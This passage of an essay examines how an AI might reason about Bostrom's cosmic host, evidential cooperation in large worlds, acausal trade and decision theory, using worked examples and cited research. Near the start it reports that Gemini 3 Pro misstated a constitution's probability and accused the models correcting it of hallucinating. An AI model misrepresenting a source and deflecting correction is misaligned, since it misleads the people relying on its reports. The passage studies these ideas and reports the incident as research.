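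The evidence is weak for other reasons too. Language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions, and the experiments changed only the text the models read, not their training. *ecl pilled models* suggests, but does not carry out, a useful check using a constitution of similar length with subtly scrambled reasoning. If Gemini's answers shifted just as much, the reasoning could not be what moved them. Newer versions have also replaced the commercial models in the study.

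The models also discussed Bostrom's idea with one another, and they generally criticised it better than they defended it. In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic to the host had largely given in by the 24th turn. One objection was that deferring to powerful aliens differs from deferring to simulators. An AI might obey aliens simply to survive, whereas learning that it lived in a simulation would force it to rethink what its values were about. Gemini 3 Pro raised the danger of impostors, which it called the "False God Exploit". But in two panel discussions, it was given the constitution that put the probability of a host at 10% and insisted that the document put it close to 90%. The other models corrected it with exact quotations, and in one discussion it accused them of hallucinating.

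## Contact compared with exposure to agents the AI will never meet

Bostrom's cosmic host includes both powers that an AI might meet and others that will always be out of its reach. Each kind could give the AI a different reason to change what it does.

Suppose the AI plans to dismantle the stars in one of its galaxies for fuel. A neighbour wants those stars left burning and threatens to seize a border galaxy if the AI goes ahead. An agent far beyond the AI's reach wants stars left burning everywhere. This agent will destroy the living planets in its own region if it expects the AI to go ahead, and spare them if it expects the AI to hold back. The AI cares about living planets wherever they are. It would lose 1 unit of value by holding back, and it values the border galaxy and the distant planets at 10 units each.

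| | The neighbour | The unreachable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is | One civilization, which the AI can eventually identify | One of perhaps very many agents whose existence the AI can only infer |
| Where it can be | Near enough for the frontiers to meet (within 33 billion light-years if both start today) | Farther away, or in another universe |
| What each side can observe | The other's light, ships and messages, after a delay | Nothing |
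| How it enforces a threat or promise | Its ships take the border galaxy or leave it alone | It acts at home on its prediction of the AI |
| When it takes effect | When the frontiers meet, probably after hundreds of millions of years | As soon as the AI can reason about it |
| What the AI must care about | Almost anything that takes resources | Events far outside its own territory |
| Whether the AI can avoid it by refusing to consider it | No, because the neighbour can still take the galaxy | Partly, because refusing can defeat a threat but also rules out a deal |

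### Where the decision theories part

Suppose the AI thinks the neighbour has a 60% chance of seizing the border galaxy if the AI dismantles the stars, and a 20% chance if it holds back. The AI's expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units if it dismantles them and 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units if it holds back. It should hold back under any of the usual decision theories, because the neighbour can see what happens to the stars and react.

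If the same percentages apply to the unreachable agent, evidential decision theory uses them in the same way and again recommends holding back. Causal decision theory recommends going ahead, because nothing the AI does can change what happens in the distant region. If the chance that the distant planets die is p, the AI expects to lose 10p by going ahead and 1 + 10p by holding back, so going ahead is better by 1 unit whatever p is.

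The AI therefore has a reason to give in to the distant agent only if it should take into account what its choice reveals about events it cannot affect.

### Oesterheld's case for the extra premise

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) defends that premise with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns each of the other players $2, and defecting earns the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects. Yet each player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do.

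If the other 19 players are exact copies of you in the same situation, they will choose whatever you choose. You then get $38 if you cooperate and $5 if you don't, so Oesterheld argues that you should cooperate. The argument also works if the other players are only similar to you. If your cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by q, you gain 19 × 2 × q = 38q dollars on average. If q is above about 13%, this is more than the $5 you give up.

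Strangers on Earth may not be that similar. When Hofstadter ran such a game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Oesterheld thinks the argument seldom matters between people, because they are few and can usually reward or punish each other directly. But a vast universe could contain so many agents that even weak correlations add up. He supposes 99.99% of them have no relevant correlation with us. If a billion remain, and our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

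This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. It differs from what Oesterheld calls acausal trade, in which the distant agent predicts what the AI will do, as in the example. If each side will cooperate only if the other does, each has to predict the other's prediction of it, which can go on forever. Computer scientists have found ways for two programs to avoid this endless series of predictions if each can read the other's source code. But an agent outside the AI's reach could not obtain the AI's code, and would have to work out from general principles what sort of AI might exist here.

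Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires only that many agents reason alike. The AI might leave its stars burning because doing so would be evidence that AIs elsewhere will spare their living planets, even if none of them has modelled this AI. The agents who benefit from the stars also need not be the ones who spare the planets.

### The causal decision theorist's answer

A causal decision theorist replies that the AI would be mistaking evidence of a good result for a way to cause it. If the AI held back, it could be more confident that the distant planets would survive, but it would not have saved any of them.

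Oesterheld discusses a standard example of this mistake. In an imaginary study, people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses, because a gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. But the gum protects people. Among those with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among those without it, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11% of non-chewers. Giving up gum because chewing suggests you have the gene would only make you more likely to die.

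Oesterheld answers that the two kinds of correlation differ. The gene influences the choice, whereas two similar minds reach the same answer by the same reasoning. Some decision theories accept this distinction and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with copies. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory among the theories that recommend cooperating with an identical agent.

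No experiment can settle the dispute. If you cooperate with a copy and do well, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you could have had $5 more. Philosophers also disagree about the best-known test case, Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. The distant agent in the example resembles Newcomb's predictor, except that the AI never sees the result of its choice.

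Causal decision theory can account for some predictions of an agent's behavior. If someone will copy or model an agent tomorrow, the agent can change itself today and so cause the copy or model to cooperate. This does not work with an unreachable agent, because the AI cannot affect that agent's model of it.

### How much ECL would change

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden estimates how much more people should care, because of ECL, about making a misaligned AI treat other civilizations well. He considers both civilizations the AI meets and those it only infers exist.

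Let f be how much we value a benefit to a random civilization, compared with the same benefit to our own values. Let a be the average influence that our choice has, through correlation, on civilizations that share our values, and b its average influence on those that do not. With ECL, the value of helping a random civilization rises from f to

f + (b/a)(1 − f)

Finnveden guesses that f is about 18% and that b/a is about a third, which raises the value from 0.18 to about 0.45, a factor of roughly 2.5. He calls these numbers terrible and thinks a more careful estimate of the factor would probably fall between 1.5 and 10.

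The number of civilizations does not appear in this formula. If the AI's choice leads a million distant AIs with other goals to spare living planets, it may also lead a million AIs that already care about living planets to spend resources on burning stars instead. More civilizations make both effects larger, so the result depends on how strongly the AI's choice correlates with the choices of each group. The correlation is strongest with an exact copy. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a conservative estimate that, if the universe is flat and large enough, each of us has an identical copy about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away. Our choices would correlate perfectly with that copy's, but it already wants what we want, so we would gain nothing by compromising with it.

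The most recent criticism of ECL, DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate much more with those who share their values. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AIs, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. If b/a were 0.03, Finnveden's formula would raise the value of helping a random civilization only from 0.18 to about 0.20.

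Finnveden also doubts that human choices reveal much about the choices of misaligned AIs, whose minds and circumstances would be very different from ours. An AI that had taken over Earth would have more in common with AIs that had taken over elsewhere, so ECL could matter more to it than to the people who built it, provided DiGiovanni is wrong about superintelligences.

### Whether the AI can refuse to think about it

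An AI that ignores its neighbour's message can still lose the border galaxy. It may be able to escape the distant agent by ignoring it, depending on why that agent would destroy its living planets.

If a distant agent would take planets only to put pressure on the AI, refusing to consider the matter is a good defence, because an agent that predicted the refusal would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. But if the agent wants the planets for raw materials, it will take them unless it gets something in return for leaving them alone, and the AI loses the chance of a deal by refusing to think about it.

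An AI that follows causal decision theory gets the same protection from threats by agents it will never meet, and misses the same deals with them. Armstrong points out in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist who will not return the favour. Threatening one from out of reach would be just as pointless. But a neighbour can threaten the same AI effectively, because the neighbour's ships can take the galaxy.

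*Implications of ECL*, another of Finnveden's notes, suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and their makers are more competent. Otherwise, the systems could make unwise commitments or learn too much too soon. Learning too much is a danger because an evidential decision theorist influences something, in the evidential sense, when its choice is evidence about that thing, so it can influence only what it has not yet found out. In Oesterheld's example, a reliable postal worker tells a player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and the player's own choice then reveals almost nothing more about them.

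### A neighbour the AI cannot yet see

The AI may at first be unable to see a civilization that it will later meet. In the earlier example at 0.8c, neither side's ships see any light from the other's expansion for 556 million years. During that time the AI must decide what to do with its stars, and it can only reason about what kind of neighbour is likely to exist and what that neighbour might want and assume about the AI. An agent bargaining with someone it could never meet would consider much the same questions.

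Unlike agents the AI will never meet, this neighbour will eventually find out what the AI did. It can use telescopes and ships to check whether the stars in galaxies near the border are still burning, and it can respond by leaving the border galaxy alone or taking it. Even an AI that considers only the causal consequences of its actions therefore has a reason to hold back before it knows whether anyone is there.

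How strong that reason is depends on the chance m that there is a neighbour who cares about the stars. If there is, holding back makes the seizure 40 percentage points less likely, which is worth 4 units to the AI. If there isn't, it gains nothing. Holding back loses 1 unit in either case, so it is worthwhile if

4m > 1

or if m is above 25%. Under SSA with Cook's balanced prior, the chance that any neighbour exists is only about 15%, so the AI should dismantle the stars. Under SIA a neighbour is almost certain, and the AI should hold back if it thinks that more than a quarter of possible neighbours would care. These figures assume a perfectly patient AI. One that discounted the future by even one part in 100 million a year would dismantle the stars in both cases.

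The AI could also broadcast its policy as soon as it began to expand, and the message would reach the neighbour's ships with the first light from that expansion. If the AI's ships sent a question when they first saw the neighbour's light, it would take about 62 million years to arrive. The answer would take another 7 million years to come back, reaching the AI's ships less than a million years before the frontiers met. Most of the 69 million years of warning would pass before either side could answer a question from the other.

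Causal decision theory treats two kinds of decision by the neighbour differently during this period. The AI can influence what the neighbour decides after seeing the AI's light by acting well beforehand. This is the exception for models that someone has yet to build. But the AI cannot affect commitments the neighbour makes before that light arrives, as it might in a commitment race. For those early commitments, as with the unreachable agent, only a decision theory that counts correlations gives the AI a reason to show restraint. The AI will still have to live with the results of those commitments, whatever its decision theory.

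### What the AI loses by finding out

The AI would also learn which side is stronger when it met a neighbour. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainties that a better-informed civilization would not have. Before contact, an AI might favour a rule that the strong spare the weak, because it could turn out to be the weak one. It would lose that reason if it learned that it was the stronger side.

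Oesterheld describes a similar problem in a game where players stand in a long line. Each can give the next player $5 or keep $2. A player who does not know its place in the line has reason to give, because the player before it probably reasons the same way and will give too. But if everyone knows their place, the first player keeps the $2 because there is nobody before it to give it anything. The second player can predict this and does the same, and so on down the line.

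Oesterheld imagines civilizations ranked by power. One finds a much weaker civilization, and its advisers recommend destroying the weaker civilization and using its resources. The weaker civilization can offer nothing in return for being spared. The stronger one might still spare it, because doing so would be evidence that even more powerful civilizations will show the same mercy. This reason is strongest when no civilization knows which is the most powerful. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might even hide to preserve that uncertainty.

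An AI could keep the rule after learning its position if it used an updateless decision theory, which follows the policy it would have committed to before learning anything. A causal decision theorist would need an ordinary reason to spare the weaker side, such as a third civilization watching.

### Few neighbours or many strangers

Cook's crowded scenario implies about 315 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the affectable universe, and his emptier one implies about seven. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), there are probably none in that volume. Only some of these civilizations would share a border with the AI, and the others could affect it mainly through their dealings with its neighbours. Bostrom's argument for a cosmic host allows for infinitely many agents beyond the AI's reach.

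A causal decision theorist gives no weight to agents the AI will never meet, however many there are. For an evidential decision theorist who cares about the whole universe, those agents could matter more than everything in the AI's own territory, because each choice the AI makes would be evidence about what vast numbers of similar agents do.

An AI unsure which decision theory is right might average over them. Oesterheld mentions an argument by Treutlein that in a large enough universe this lets non-causal theories dominate. If the AI gives ECL a 1% chance of being right, ten million extra cooperators still count as 100,000. But this kind of averaging lets a theory dominate just because the stakes would be higher if it were true, which is a good reason to distrust the method. In an infinite universe the sums may not be meaningful, because saving a planet leaves the total number of living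 planets infinite. Oesterheld acknowledges this difficulty but expects a solution to preserve most of his conclusions.

Researchers also disagree about whether ECL deserves attention now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of ECL says the subject is not a current priority for the organisation. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively favours encouraging ECL, because everyone can be better off if each spends less on private goals and more on things they all value.

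The possibility of contact gives an AI a stronger reason to prepare than the existence of agents it will never meet does. This reason depends on neighbours existing and the AI being patient, but astronomers could find evidence of neighbours, and the AI's makers might be able to test its patience. It also applies to an AI that cares only about its own galaxies, because a neighbour can take them. The second reason requires the AI to care about places it will never see, to accept a disputed decision theory, and to make decisions that correlate with those of agents whose goals differ from its own.

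Finnveden's list of preparations includes making AIs less spiteful and keeping them from making bad early decisions, which could benefit civilizations that an AI meets as well as those it never does. The two cases differ when the AI must give something up where no neighbour can see it. If it wants to dismantle stars near Earth, the neighbour at the border would not see them disappear for 500 million years. The AI would then have little reason to spare them for the neighbour's sake, and its decision would depend mainly on whether it accepted Oesterheld's premise.
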